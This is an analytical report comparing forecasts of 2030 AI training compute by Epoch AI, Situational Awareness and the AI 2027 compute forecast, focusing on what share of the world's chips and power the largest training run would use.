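If total investment reached only $3 trillion and someone still built the trillion-dollar cluster, its share would be a third. The cluster's cost is also uncertain. In the opening chapter, Aschenbrenner calls a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars very likely by the end of 2027 and one costing over $100 billion only plausible. Situational Awareness projects "$100B or $1T clusters" for the end of the decade, with the larger figure close to the limit of what big companies could afford. A $100 billion cluster would be just over 1% of $8 trillion in annual investment. Aschenbrenner also thinks a cluster costing about $100 billion or less would probably be enough for AGI, meaning AI that can do the work of an AI researcher.

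## What share does the AI 2027 compute forecast assign to its training runs?

Dean's forecast ends in December 2027 and gives no figure for 2030. For the years it covers, it implies that the leading AI company's training run uses between 2.4% and 5% of the world's AI chips. The share rises until early 2027, as the company acquires chips faster than the rest of the world, and then falls as it shifts compute from training to research. Dean says little about later years except that limits on wafer production would slow the growth of chip production from 1.65-fold a year to about 1.25-fold.

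### The world stock and the leader's part of it

Dean expects the world's stock of AI compute to grow about 2.25-fold a year. He expects chips to do 1.35 times as much computing for their size each year, and factories to make 1.65 times as much chip area. The growth in chip area depends on two late stages of manufacturing: advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and production of the fast, stacked memory that AI chips need. He expects capacity in both to double every year, but divides that growth by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make.

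| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chips, in H100e | 2 million | 5 million | 11 million | 25 million | 60 million |
| World stock at year end, in H100e | 4 million | 8.5 million | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |

The scenario's rapid AI progress adds little to these totals. Automated chip design makes the average new chip of 2027 about 2.4 times as efficient as an H100 instead of 2.2 times, which adds about 5 million H100e. The early part of the projection has held up fairly well. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports a total of more than 15 million H100e in January 2026, somewhat below the table's 18 million.

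Dean then estimates who uses the chips, whether or not they own them. He takes OpenAI as the leading company, purely as an illustration.

| User | Share of world stock, end of 2024 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 20% |
| Google, AGI development | 6% | 16% |
| xAI | 2% | 12% |
| China, AGI development | 2% to 3% | 12% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% |
| Meta, AGI development | 4% | 6% |
| Other users in the United States | 23% | 11% |
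| Other users in the rest of the world | 18% | 11% |

"AGI development" excludes uses such as recommendation algorithms, which used most of Google's and Meta's AI chips in 2024. Dean expects Google to increase the portion of its compute used for AGI development from 30% to 90%. Google's share as a user therefore almost triples, even though its share as an owner falls from 21% to 18%.

Together, the six AI efforts at the top of the table go from about 23% of the world's compute to 77%. OpenAI's share can quadruple while all its rivals gain too, because the shares of smaller companies, ordinary cloud customers and the older businesses of Google and Meta shrink. Dean expects AI revenues in the tens of billions of dollars a year to pay for this shift. He also forecasts that the leading company will build its own data centres from late 2026, spending about $90 billion to acquire 6% of the world's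 compute.

His summary gives a range of 15% to 20% for each of the two or three largest users, and he says the projections for the "leading company" could describe any of the top three. He models a single leader because he expects a lead to compound, as better models bring in more revenue and speed up the company's own research. The leader's growth has been close to the forecast so far. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100e in 2025, and the forecast gives the leader 1.6 million for July 2025 to February 2026.

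### Why training gets a smaller part in 2027

Until the end of 2026, the leading company uses 40% of its compute for training. A year later it uses 20%.

| Use of the company's compute | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 27% | 22% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 22% | 22% |
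| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 21% | 28% | 35% |
| Automated research | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| Average compute, in H100e | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 7 million | 9 million | 12 million | 15 million |

The drop depends on an event in the scenario. In March 2027 the company's AI systems become good enough to take over its coding, and from then on it has plenty of research labour. What it lacks is compute for testing the ideas, so experiments grow from 6% of its compute to 35%. Running the automated researchers takes only 6%, because adding more of them would use up compute that the experiments need. Customers get less because the company delays the release of its best models while it uses them for its own research. (The last column describes the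 branch of the scenario in which the company keeps racing its competitors.)

Training compute grows in absolute terms. Between the first and last quarters of 2027, the company gains 8 million H100e, of which experiments get about 4.3 million, synthetic data 1.4 million and training 0.9 million. Dean expects the company to hold training roughly constant partly for security, because training at more sites means copying the model to more places where someone could steal it.

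The evidence for the starting point in 2024 is thin. Dean uses OpenAI's reported costs to estimate that it had an average of 250,000 H100s that year. He checks the part that serves customers against a February 2024 statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company's models generated 100 billion words a day. After allowing for growth and for the text that users put in, Dean arrives at about 2 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, roughly what 75,000 H100s could process. The 20% for synthetic data and the 4% for experiments have no comparable check, and any error in them would change the share left for training.

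### The five training runs

Dean's table gives the stock, the developer share and the training fraction for five models, Agent-0 to Agent-4. Multiplying the developer share by the training fraction gives each model's run share, which Dean doesn't calculate himself.

| Model | Training period | World stock, in H100e | Developer share | Training fraction | Run share (calculated) | Training compute, in FLOP |
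|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 to May 2025 | 10 million | 6% | 40% | 2.4% | 1e27 |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 to February 2026 | 18 million | 9% | 40% | 3.6% | 4e27 |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 to March 2027 | 38 million | 14% | 36% | 5.0% | 2e28 |
| Agent-3 | March to August 2027 | 60 million | 16% | 24% | 3.8% | 1e28 more |
| Agent-4 | August to December 2027 | 80 million | 18% | 20% | 3.6% | 1e28 more |

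From Agent-0 to Agent-4, the developer's share of the world's chips triples, but the fraction of its compute that goes to training halves, so the training run's share of the world's chips grows by only 50%. If training still received 40% of the company's compute in late 2027, Agent-4's training run would occupy 7.2% of the world's chips.

Agent-2 has the largest share, 36%, which is an average of the 40% for 2026 and the 30% for early 2027, weighted by the company's growing stock of chips. Taking 14% of 38 million H100e, and then 36% of that, gives 1.9 million for the run. At 1e15 FLOP/s each and 30% utilisation, these chips deliver 5.7e20 FLOP/s, or 1.8e28 FLOP over twelve months, which rounds to the 2e28 in the table. The same method reproduces the other figures except Agent-0's, for which it gives about 1.5e27 FLOP instead of 1e27.

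The forecast uses inconsistent utilisation figures, though they don't affect the share assigned to training runs. The usage section uses 30%, but the summary uses 40%, which would raise Agent-2's training compute to 2.4e28 FLOP. A footnote gives estimates for OpenAI in 2024 of 35% for pre-training and 20% for post-training. Those rates would lower Agent-2's training compute to about 1.5e28 FLOP.

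A run's FLOP also depends on its duration. The text of *AI 2027* describes new data centres that could train a model with 1e28 FLOP, which would take 150 days according to a footnote. At 40% utilisation, that run would need 1.9 million H100e, the same as Agent-2, so it would have the same run share but about half the FLOP. Agent-2's twelve-month run is also longer than Epoch AI's economic limit of about nine months. Stopping after nine months would cut Agent-2 to about 1.4e28 FLOP.

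### How much of this is one run?

Dean's table assigns all of the company's training compute to one model at a time, which overstates that model's share. For 2024, that compute is 40% of 250,000 chips, or 100,000 chips for the whole year, which comes to 1.2 million chip-months. But the large pre-training run that he thinks OpenAI carried out used 100,000 H100s for four months, and reinforcement learning used the same number for two and a half months. Together they account for 650,000 chip-months, a little over half of the total.

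He also thinks OpenAI's largest well-connected cluster had only about 100,000 H100s at the time, but Agent-0 requires an average of 240,000 H100e. The company could spread a run over two or three data centres, which he expects it to try, or use the other chips for other models. The run shares in the table are therefore best read as upper limits for one model, given the forecast's other assumptions.

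These run shares include post-training (mostly reinforcement learning), which grows from 40% of training compute in 2024 to 60% in 2026 and 95% by late 2027. Applying those proportions to Agent-2's training period leaves about a third of its compute, or 6e27 FLOP, for pre-training. Counting only pre-training would give Agent-2 a run share of about 1.6%. Including synthetic data, as the EU guidelines do, would give a share of about 8% if all of that data went into Agent-2. The definition alone can therefore change the share by a factor of five.

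The boundary between runs is even less clear for Agent-3 and Agent-4, because the company does no large pre-training run in 2027 and keeps post-training its 2026 model. Agent-3 is therefore Agent-2 with another 1e28 FLOP of training, and Agent-4 adds 1e28 more, for a total of 4e28. This could be counted as three runs, the largest using 2e28 FLOP, or as one 21-month run of 4e28 FLOP. Counting it as one run doubles the size of the largest run, but its average share is about 4.3%, close to the shares of the separate stages.

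Developers already seem to work this way. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which also published the scenario, says that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are probably continuations of the same base model. This is an outside guess that OpenAI hasn't confirmed. If it is right, anyone projecting "the largest run in 2030" has to define when one model ends and the next begins.

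### The share in dollars

The forecast also includes two different projections of the leading company's spending on compute. The figures are $30 billion for 2026 and $120 billion for 2027 in the section on compute usage, and $40 billion and $100 billion in the section on finances. The table below compares both projections with Dean's projection of the world's spending on AI data centres, and applies the training fraction, which averages about 24% over 2027.

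| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World spending on AI data centres | $270 billion | $400 billion | $600 billion | $1 trillion |
| Leading company's spending on compute | $5.4 to $6 billion | $12.5 to $16 billion | $30 to $40 billion | $100 to $120 billion |
| Company's spending relative to the world's | 2% | 3% to 4% | 5% to 7% | 10% to 12% |
| Training only, relative to the world's | 0.8% to 0.9% | 1.3% to 1.6% | 2% to 2.7% | 2.4% to 2.8% |

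These percentages aren't true shares, because the numerator is a year's rent and running costs and the denominator is investment. In 2026 the company pays $7,500 to $10,000 to use one H100e for a year, while global investment is $24,000 per new H100e, including the data centre around it.

Buying Agent-2's 1.9 million H100e at that price would cost about $46 billion, or 7.7% of the year's investment. That share is about three to four times the 2% to 2.7% in the table, for a similar number of chips. This purchase cost is the better comparison with the trillion-dollar cluster in Situational Awareness, because that cluster is also a purchase.

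OpenAI's spending has grown faster than both series. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* cites testimony by Greg Brockman, the company's president, that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the amount in 2025. Its largest training run may not be growing as quickly, because the money also pays for experiments and for serving customers.

### Confidence and later revisions

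Dean labels the section containing the table of training runs "informed", but the table's training fractions come from the section he calls a "best guess", so the run shares are no more certain than a best guess. He adds that everything after the section on who uses the chips depends much more on the scenario's rapid progress. The 40% is an estimate of what a real company did in 2024, while the 20% for late 2027 assumes a company where AI has already taken over much of the research.

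Some of the AI Futures Project's later findings suggest that the forecast assigned too much compute to the largest run. Its review in early 2026 found that compute was growing mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. The project's best guess was that no single run had used more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, although it described its uncertainty as extremely wide. In the forecast, training compute quadruples from Agent-0 to Agent-1, which finishes training in February 2026. If the chips arrived roughly on schedule and no run made that jump, developers were putting a smaller share of their chips into one run than the forecast assumed, or running it for less time.

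*AI 2027* put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but in its review the AI Futures Project estimated a lead of zero to two months by early 2026. The smaller lead weakens the argument that a growing lead will help one company reach 20% of the world's compute, though several companies could still each reach 15% by displacing other users.

The group's newer estimates of global AI compute are also lower. The compute forecast for *Europe 2031*, a separate scenario about European AI policy, attributes to the group a 2025 estimate of 435 GW by 2030. A preview version of that forecast gives the group's more recent figure as 300 GW. If the largest run used the same share of global compute and chips were equally efficient, it would be about 30% smaller.

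The timing of automation matters more for the training fraction. The AI Futures Project found that progress on its quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. After also accounting for slower growth in training compute and research staff, it moved the period between full automation of coding and superintelligence from 2027 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The group's next scenario, *AI 2040*, has superintelligence arriving in 2030 unless governments intervene. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's timelines only slightly.

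These revisions don't change the 20% developer share or the training fractions of 40% and 20%. But if the fall in the training fraction is delayed along with the automation that causes it, training would still take about 40% of the leader's compute in 2027 and might not drop to 20% until around 2030.

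## How far apart are the three shares when measured the same way?

As a fraction of the world's chips, the share in Epoch AI's 2024 report is about five times the largest share in Dean's forecast. The gap shrinks to about twofold after accounting for the length of each run. It disappears for the 2e29 FLOP run the report is known for, because the report's 26% share is for a larger run.

### The common table

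Epoch AI's report takes up two columns because it describes two runs. The chip-limited run is the largest that chip supply would allow, and the 26% share is part of that calculation. The trend run uses 2e29 FLOP, the amount training compute would reach if it kept growing at its historical rate. The other columns show the 2030 cluster from Situational Awareness and the Agent-2 model from Dean's forecast. Agent-2 has the largest run share of any model in that forecast, but it finishes training in March 2027.

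Upright figures come directly from the forecasts. Figures in italics are calculated from a forecast's other numbers, and a dash means the forecast gives too little information to calculate the figure.

| | Chip-limited run | Trend run | Trillion-dollar cluster | Agent-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World stock, in H100e | *385 million* | *385 million* | *850 million* | 38 million |
| Chips in the run, in H100e | 100 million | 16 million | 100 million at most | *1.9 million* |
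| Run share | 26% | *4%* | *12% at most* | *5%* |
| Length of the run | *4.3 months* | 6 months | – | 12 months |
| Year share | *9%* | *2%* | – | *5%* |
| Cluster ratio | *46%* | *7%* | *12.5%* | *8%* |
| Number format | 8-bit | 8-bit | – | 16-bit |
| Utilisation | 40% | 40% | – | 30% |
| Training compute, in FLOP | 9e29 | 2e29 | *2e29* | 2e28 |

Agent-2's figures include reinforcement learning. Epoch AI and Aschenbrenner don't separate it from pre-training.

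Epoch AI allows runs of two to nine months but doesn't give a single length for the chip-limited run. At the 8-bit rate and 40% utilisation, 100 million H100e deliver 8e22 FLOP/s, so they need 4.3 months to reach 9e29 FLOP.

Epoch AI's cluster ratios depend on how fast the stock of chips grows. The report projects that chip production will grow by 30% to 100% a year and chip performance by 44%, so the computing power of each year's new chips is about 2.3 times that of the previous year's. At that rate, the stock in any year is about 1.8 times that year's purchases. If every H100e costs the same, a run share of 26% then becomes a cluster ratio of 46%.

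For the trillion-dollar cluster, the stock of 850 million H100e is the sum of four years of shipments. Situational Awareness implies shipments of about 100 million in 2028 and 485 million in 2030, and the figures for the other two years come from assuming steady growth.

### The gap on each measure

By run share, the chip-limited run uses 26% of the world's chips and Agent-2 uses 5%, a fivefold gap. But Agent-2 uses its chips for a whole year and the chip-limited run uses them for 4.3 months, so by year share the gap is 9% to 5%, or a little under twofold. If the chip-limited run lasted six months, its year share would be 13% and the gap would be 2.6-fold, about half the gap in run share. The difference looks largest by cluster ratio, at about sixfold.

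The trend run uses 4% of the stock for six months, which is slightly less than Agent-2's run share and less than half of Agent-2's year share. Quoting 26% as the share of the world's chips used for a 2e29 FLOP run overstates that share about sixfold.

The trend run's share is 20% of American AI power, compared with 4% of the world's chip stock. The share is larger because the 30 GW of American AI power that Epoch AI projects would support only about 70 million H100 equivalents, less than a fifth of the world stock in its chip projection.

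### How long does the run occupy the trillion-dollar cluster?

Aschenbrenner doesn't say how long the main run would take. The closest figure he gives is the three months in the GPT-4 rental estimate that he criticises. The table below shows what different run lengths would imply if the run used the whole cluster and the cluster lasted four years. The FLOP figures assume 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation.

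| Length of the run | Year share | Cost of the time used, relative to $8 trillion | Training compute, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2% | 0.5% | 2e29 |
| 3 months | 3% | 0.8% | 3e29 |
| 6 months | 6% | 1.6% | 6e29 |
| 12 months | 12% | 3.1% | 1.3e30 |

If the run lasts three months, its year share is 3%, smaller than Agent-2's 5%, even though its run share is more than twice Agent-2's. Both the ranking of the forecasts and the size of the gap between them depend on the measure.

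An eighth of the industry's investment buys the cluster, but a three-month run would use up less than 1% of that year's investment.

### Extending AI 2027 to 2030

This extension is an illustration, not Dean's projection. Dean assumes that chip production grows 1.25-fold a year after 2027 and that chip efficiency grows 1.35-fold a year. Multiplying these rates gives 1.69-fold yearly growth in the computing power of new chips. The extension also uses Dean's assumption that chips retire after four years.

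| | 2027 (Dean) | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chips, in H100e | 60 million | 101 million | 171 million | 288 million |
| World stock at year end, in H100e | 100 million | 197 million | 357 million | 620 million |

The stock averages about 490 million H100e during 2030. Dean's last three training runs have run shares of 3.6% to 5%. If the largest run of 2030 similarly takes 4% to 5% of the stock for the whole year, it would have 20 to 24 million H100e. At Dean's 16-bit rate and 30% utilisation, the run would perform 1.9e29 to 2.3e29 FLOP, including reinforcement learning.

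If chip production kept growing 1.65-fold a year instead, the same share would give 3e29 to 4e29 FLOP.

Dean would have good reasons to reject this extension. His scenario has superintelligent AI by the end of 2027, and he expects hardware invented in the second half of that year to be in wide use in 2028, so earlier growth rates would be a poor guide to what follows. The chips in the extension would also draw about 215 GW, well below the AI Futures Project's more recent estimate of 300 GW of AI compute by 2030.

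The share is also doubtful because the leading company's training compute barely grows during 2027. If the company were still training on the 3 million H100e it uses late that year, its run share in 2030 would be 0.6%, and a year of training would use about 3e28 FLOP. Dean also expects the company's most capable model to shrink from 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 2 trillion over 2027, because algorithms improve quickly. The company therefore has little reason to attempt a run ten times the size of Agent-2's.

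The extension makes more sense if Dean is right about chips but the automation of AI research arrives late. Even then, a run share of 4% to 5% may be too low. If a leader had 20% of the world's chips and still put 40% of them into training, its run share would be 8% and its run would reach almost 4e29 FLOP.

### Why all three arrive at about 2e29 FLOP

Epoch AI and Situational Awareness both reach about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute by extending past growth, without using a share. Epoch AI starts from Llama 3.1 with growth of 4.1-fold a year, and Situational Awareness starts from GPT-4 with about 3.2-fold. Extending similar trends gives similar results, so their agreement provides very little evidence about whether the world will build enough chips or give enough of them to one run.

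The agreement is also partly luck. Aschenbrenner applies slower growth to GPT-4, which was ahead of the trend, while Epoch AI applies faster growth to Llama 3.1, which came two years later but used less than twice as much compute. If they swapped growth rates, GPT-4's compute would grow to 1.7e30 FLOP by 2030 and Llama 3.1's to only 3.8e28, a difference of more than fortyfold.

GPT-4's training compute is also uncertain. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Aschenbrenner's range as 8e24 to 4e25 FLOP. A training run 10,000 times larger would use 8e28 to 4e29 FLOP.

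Dean starts from factory output, so extending his forecast gives better evidence, though that evidence isn't fully independent either. He takes his rate of chip improvement from Epoch AI and compares his estimates of who owned the chips in early 2024 with Epoch AI's ranges. He also supports his figure for OpenAI's 2024 pre-training run by noting that it fits the company's historical scaling trend. Epoch AI also thanks him in its report.

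Dean's path to 2030 also differs in shape from Epoch AI's trend. Agent-2 reaches 2e28 FLOP in March 2027, when the trend would be below 2e27. The extension meets the trend in 2030 only because growth slows sharply after 2027 and the share is set at 4% to 5%. Neither assumption comes from a 2030 forecast by Dean.

Comparing the number of chips in each run and the work each chip does shows how such different hardware can produce the same total.

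| | World stock, in H100e | Run share | Chips in the run, in H100e | FLOP per H100e over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend run | 385 million | 4% | 16 million | 1.3e22 |
| Trillion-dollar cluster | 850 million | 12% | 100 million | 2e21 |
| AI 2027, extended | 490 million | 4% to 5% | 20 to 24 million | 9.5e21 |

The trillion-dollar cluster has about six times as many chips as the trend run, but each chip does about a sixth as much computation. That follows from scaling GPT-4's cluster and compute by the same factor, which in effect assumes that the run again lasts two or three months and gains nothing from 8-bit numbers.

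Two forecasts can also assign very different shares to a single run but give it nearly the same amount of hardware, because their totals differ. Epoch AI's 26% of American AI power would supply about 18 million H100e, from a total of 70 million. In the extension of AI 2027, the run gets 4% of the world's 490 million H100e, which is 20 million.

The extended AI 2027 run and the trend run match partly because Dean and Epoch AI count compute differently. Dean counts 16-bit operations at 30% utilisation, and Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations at 40%. By Epoch AI's count, the extended AI 2027 run would be 5e29 to 6e29 FLOP, about 2.5 to 3 times the trend run.

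### Why one forecast needs 6 GW and another 100 GW

The trend run needs about 6 GW and the trillion-dollar cluster 100 GW, although both correspond to roughly 2e29 FLOP. Aschenbrenner assumes 1 kW per H100e in every year, so his power estimate grows in proportion to the number of chips. If Epoch AI had scaled Llama 3.1's power the same way, it would have estimated 135 GW. It estimates 6 GW because it also allows for better chips, 8-bit numbers and a longer run.

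The ratio of 100 GW to 6 GW is about 17, and it breaks down into three parts if the trillion-dollar cluster uses 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation:

- Epoch AI's chips of 2030 draw about 0.43 kW per H100e, compared with Aschenbrenner's 1 kW, a factor of 2.4.
- 8-bit numbers give a factor of 2.
- The trillion-dollar cluster would finish 2e29 FLOP in about 58 days, while Epoch AI spreads the run over 216 days. That is a factor of 3.7.

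The difference in run length affects how much capacity a company has to build, but not how much energy the run uses. If both clusters drew full power throughout, the run would use about 140 TWh on the trillion-dollar cluster, only about five times the 29 TWh it would use under Epoch AI's assumptions.

The two figures also cover different things. After its 58 days, the 100 GW cluster would be free for other models and experiments for the rest of the year, whereas the 6 GW covers only the chips in one run while it lasts. A developer that put 80% of its compute into that run, as Epoch AI assumes, would need 7 GW in total, and one that put in 40% would need 14 GW.

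Situational Awareness says that chips might become more efficient than its table assumes, in which case Aschenbrenner would expect companies to use the same amount of power and get more computing from it. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about chips, number format and run length, 100 GW would support a run of 3.5e30 FLOP, about 17 times the size that all three forecasts seem to agree on.

Later projections are much closer to 6 GW. Epoch AI, working with the Electric Power Research Institute, expects the largest training runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 GW. It finds more than 100 GW plausible for all AI data centres worldwide, which is about as much as Aschenbrenner's single cluster would need. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolates the growth of the largest clusters instead of the largest runs, and projects that the leading cluster in June 2030 will need 9 GW and cost $200 billion. The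 extended AI 2027 run would need 5 to 7 GW if its chips drew Dean's figure of 0.55 kW per H100e in 2027 and became 26% more efficient each year.

Much of the remaining uncertainty is about run length. In the joint analysis, Epoch AI expects run length to grow by only 10% to 20% a year, because many runs already last more than 100 days and developers want to move on to better methods. If developers make up for shorter runs with larger clusters, power demand will be towards the top of the 4 to 16 GW range. They might instead accept slower growth in training compute, in which case the largest run of 2030 would fall short of the trend even with enough chips and power.

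## How much does projected 2030 training compute change with the share?

If nothing else changes, halving the share halves the training compute. The table below applies six shares to the same 2030 world stock, the 385 million H100e implied by Epoch AI's 2024 report. Each run uses 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation and lasts 4.3 months, like the report's chip-limited run.

| Share of the world's chips | Chips in the run, in H100e | Training compute, in FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4 |
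|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 154 million | 1.4e30 | 2,800 |
| 26% | 100 million | 9e29 | 1,800 |
| 10% | 39 million | 3.5e29 | 700 |
| 5% | 19 million | 1.7e29 | 350 |
| 1% | 3.9 million | 3.5e28 | 70 |
| 0.5% | 1.9 million | 1.7e28 | 35 |

Epoch AI's interval of 16% to 40% covers runs from 5.5e29 to 1.4e30 FLOP. The bottom rows are far outside that interval, but they are closer to what the largest recent runs seem to have used. (One reason for low shares is that final training runs are a small part of research spending on compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.)

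Even a run with 0.5% of the projected stock would use 35 times as much compute as xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run known to Epoch AI. That stock is about 19 times the roughly 20 million H100e that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025, so a run can use a very small share of it and still exceed Grok 4.

### What a smaller share means in years

A reduction in the share can also be expressed as a delay, the extra time it takes training compute to reach the same level. The delay in years is the logarithm of the factor by which the share falls, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which compute grows each year. If the share falls tenfold and compute grows threefold a year, the delay is ln(10) / ln(3), or about 2.1 years.

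| Yearly growth in compute | Twofold reduction | Fivefold reduction | Tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25x | 10 months | 2.0 years | 2.8 years |
| 3x | 8 months | 1.5 years | 2.1 years |
| 4x | 6 months | 1.2 years | 1.7 years |

The fivefold column roughly matches the difference between Epoch AI's 26% share and the 5% share for Agent-2 in Dean's forecast. Reducing the share from 26% to 0.5% is a 52-fold cut, which corresponds to a delay of 2.9 to 4.9 years.

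The right growth rate depends on the question. Training compute has historically grown fourfold a year, so using that rate shows how far a run falls behind the historical trend. If a 2030 run is half the expected size, the trend would have reached that size six months earlier.

A developer whose low share doesn't rise can't count on fourfold annual growth, because its compute grows no faster than the world stock. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold because its share was rising. At a fixed share, threefold annual growth is therefore a reasonable assumption for the next year or two.

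The 2.25x rate comes from Dean's forecast for the world stock up to 2027 and suits the later 2020s better if growth continues to slow. Growth has already slowed. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. It also sees signs of a further slowdown, but these aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

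The largest run's compute may grow more slowly than 2.25x a year after 2030, so the missing compute could take longer to arrive. In its median scenario, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes that investment in the largest run grows by only 20% a year after 2030 because power and chips run short. If each dollar also buys 30% more computing power every year, the largest run grows 1.56-fold a year. At that rate, making up for a halved share would take about 19 months, and making up for a tenfold reduction would take more than five years.

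### The smallest share that allows a 2e29 FLOP run

A six-month training run of 2e29 FLOP needs 16 million H100 equivalents, about 4% of the world's chips. But it also needs 6 GW of power, which is 20% of the 30 GW for American AI in Epoch AI's 2024 report.

A developer with 26% of both chips and power would have six times the chips it needs, but only a third more power than it needs. With a 10% share, it would still have more than twice the chips it needs, but only half the power. So an error in the share is much more likely to rule out the run if power is the limit.

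These thresholds also depend on run length. The run would need about 8% of the chips to finish in three months, and less than 3% to finish in nine. Finishing in 100 days instead of 216 would take about 13 GW, or 43% of the 30 GW, which is above Epoch AI's interval for the share.

Epoch AI has since raised its projection for American AI power, and in a joint analysis with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) finds more than 50 GW plausible by 2030. The full white paper, EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), gives a range based on four methods and assumes the United States keeps half of the world's capacity.

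| Projected AI power in 2030 | Total | Share needed for a 6 GW run |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 report | 30 GW | 20% |
| United States, joint analysis | 50 GW | 12% |
| United States, range across methods | 30 to 70 GW | 9% to 20% |
| World, joint analysis | 100 GW | 6% |
| World, range across methods | 60 to 140 GW | 4% to 10% |

The bottom of the range already looks too low. It relies on Bloomberg Intelligence's forecast that AI capex will grow only 5% a year from $371 billion in 2025, but Epoch AI expects capex to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. The top of the range assumes that chip production grows 70% a year.

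EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) also suggests more power than the 2024 report assumed. It projects that data centres of all kinds will use 9% to 17% of American electricity in 2030, which would average 43 to 81 GW at the 2023 level of electricity production. The 2024 report's 90 GW of total data-centre capacity would use an average of about 45 GW at half load, near the bottom of EPRI's range.

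More power doesn't necessarily make the 2e29 FLOP run easier, because newer estimates of the fraction used for training are lower. Epoch AI now thinks that training, experiments and inference each use roughly a third of AI power. If one company had 33% of American AI power and used a third of that for a single training run, the run would get 11% of 50 GW, or 5.5 GW. That is less than the 8 GW in the 2024 report and just short of the 6 GW the run needs.

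The 4% threshold for chips may also be too low. At the efficiency Epoch AI expected in 2024, 385 million H100e would draw about 164 GW, more than any of the four methods projects for the world. If only 100 GW is available, it can power about 235 million H100e, of which 16 million is 7%.

A developer might get round the power limit by paying for new power stations. Epoch AI puts the construction cost of a gas-fired plant at about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 with carbon capture. At those prices, 6 GW would cost $5 billion to $15 billion, compared with around $100 billion for the chips in a six-month run. Time is a bigger obstacle than money, because new transmission lines typically take about ten years and new plants have recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection. A developer that wants extra power in 2030 therefore has to start well in advance.

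### Where a smaller share doesn't mean a smaller run

Epoch AI's 2024 model sets a minimum on the power available to a training run, whatever the share. It compares a run spread across many data centres, which gets a share of all American AI power, with a run on one campus, which gets the campus's entire 1 to 5 GW, and uses the larger. With 30 GW of American AI power in total, a 5 GW campus allows a larger run than the distributed network if the share is below 17%, and a 1 GW campus does so below 3%.

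The model sets no minimum for chips, so if the share is low enough, chips become the tighter limit and the run again shrinks in proportion to the share. The table below shows this for a 2.2 GW campus, the geometric midpoint of Epoch AI's range, with the same share applied to chips and to the 30 GW of power. Chip-limited runs last 4.3 months and power-limited runs last 216 days.

| Share | Limit from chips, in FLOP | Limit from distributed power | Limit from one campus | Largest feasible run |
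|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.4e30 | 4e29 | 7e28 | 4e29 |
| 26% | 9e29 | 2.6e29 | 7e28 | 2.6e29 |
| 10% | 3.5e29 | 1e29 | 7e28 | 1e29 |
| 5% | 1.7e29 | 5e28 | 7e28 | 7e28 |
| 1% | 3.5e28 | 1e28 | 7e28 | 3.5e28 |
| 0.5% | 1.7e28 | 5e27 | 7e28 | 1.7e28 |

The share falls 80-fold from the top row to the bottom, but the run shrinks only about 23-fold. Between roughly 7% and 2%, the share does not affect the run's size, because the campus determines it.

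I would be wrong to treat this floor as a physical minimum, though.

It assigns the whole campus to one run, and a 2.2 GW campus is 7% of the 30 GW. A developer with only 1% of American AI power would have 0.3 GW and couldn't own such a campus. A company that does own one may also use it for other work. EPRI gives the example of a campus of about 2 GW that Amazon and Anthropic are planning. It could support one enormous run, but Amazon may use it for smaller models or inference if runs of that size prove unnecessary.

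According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power capacity of the largest single campus has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, the largest campus would grow from 1 GW to 5 GW in about two years, so the floor in 2030 could be higher than the 2024 report assumed. Local grids may prevent this. Epoch AI thought a single location was unlikely to exceed 10 GW, about the total it projected for all data centres in Northern Virginia.

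Three other limits in the model put a ceiling on the run, whatever the share:

- **Data:** 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP
- **Bandwidth between data centres:** 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP
- **Latency, the unavoidable delay in each training step:** 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP

The limit on training data could matter even at a low share. Epoch AI assumes that developers use 20 tokens for each parameter, in which case training compute grows with the square of the amount of data. A run of 2e29 FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens, but the indexed web has only about 500 trillion tokens of text. Images and video could fill the gap, but nobody knows how useful they will be. If the amount of usable data is at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, a developer would gain nothing from a share above about 2%.

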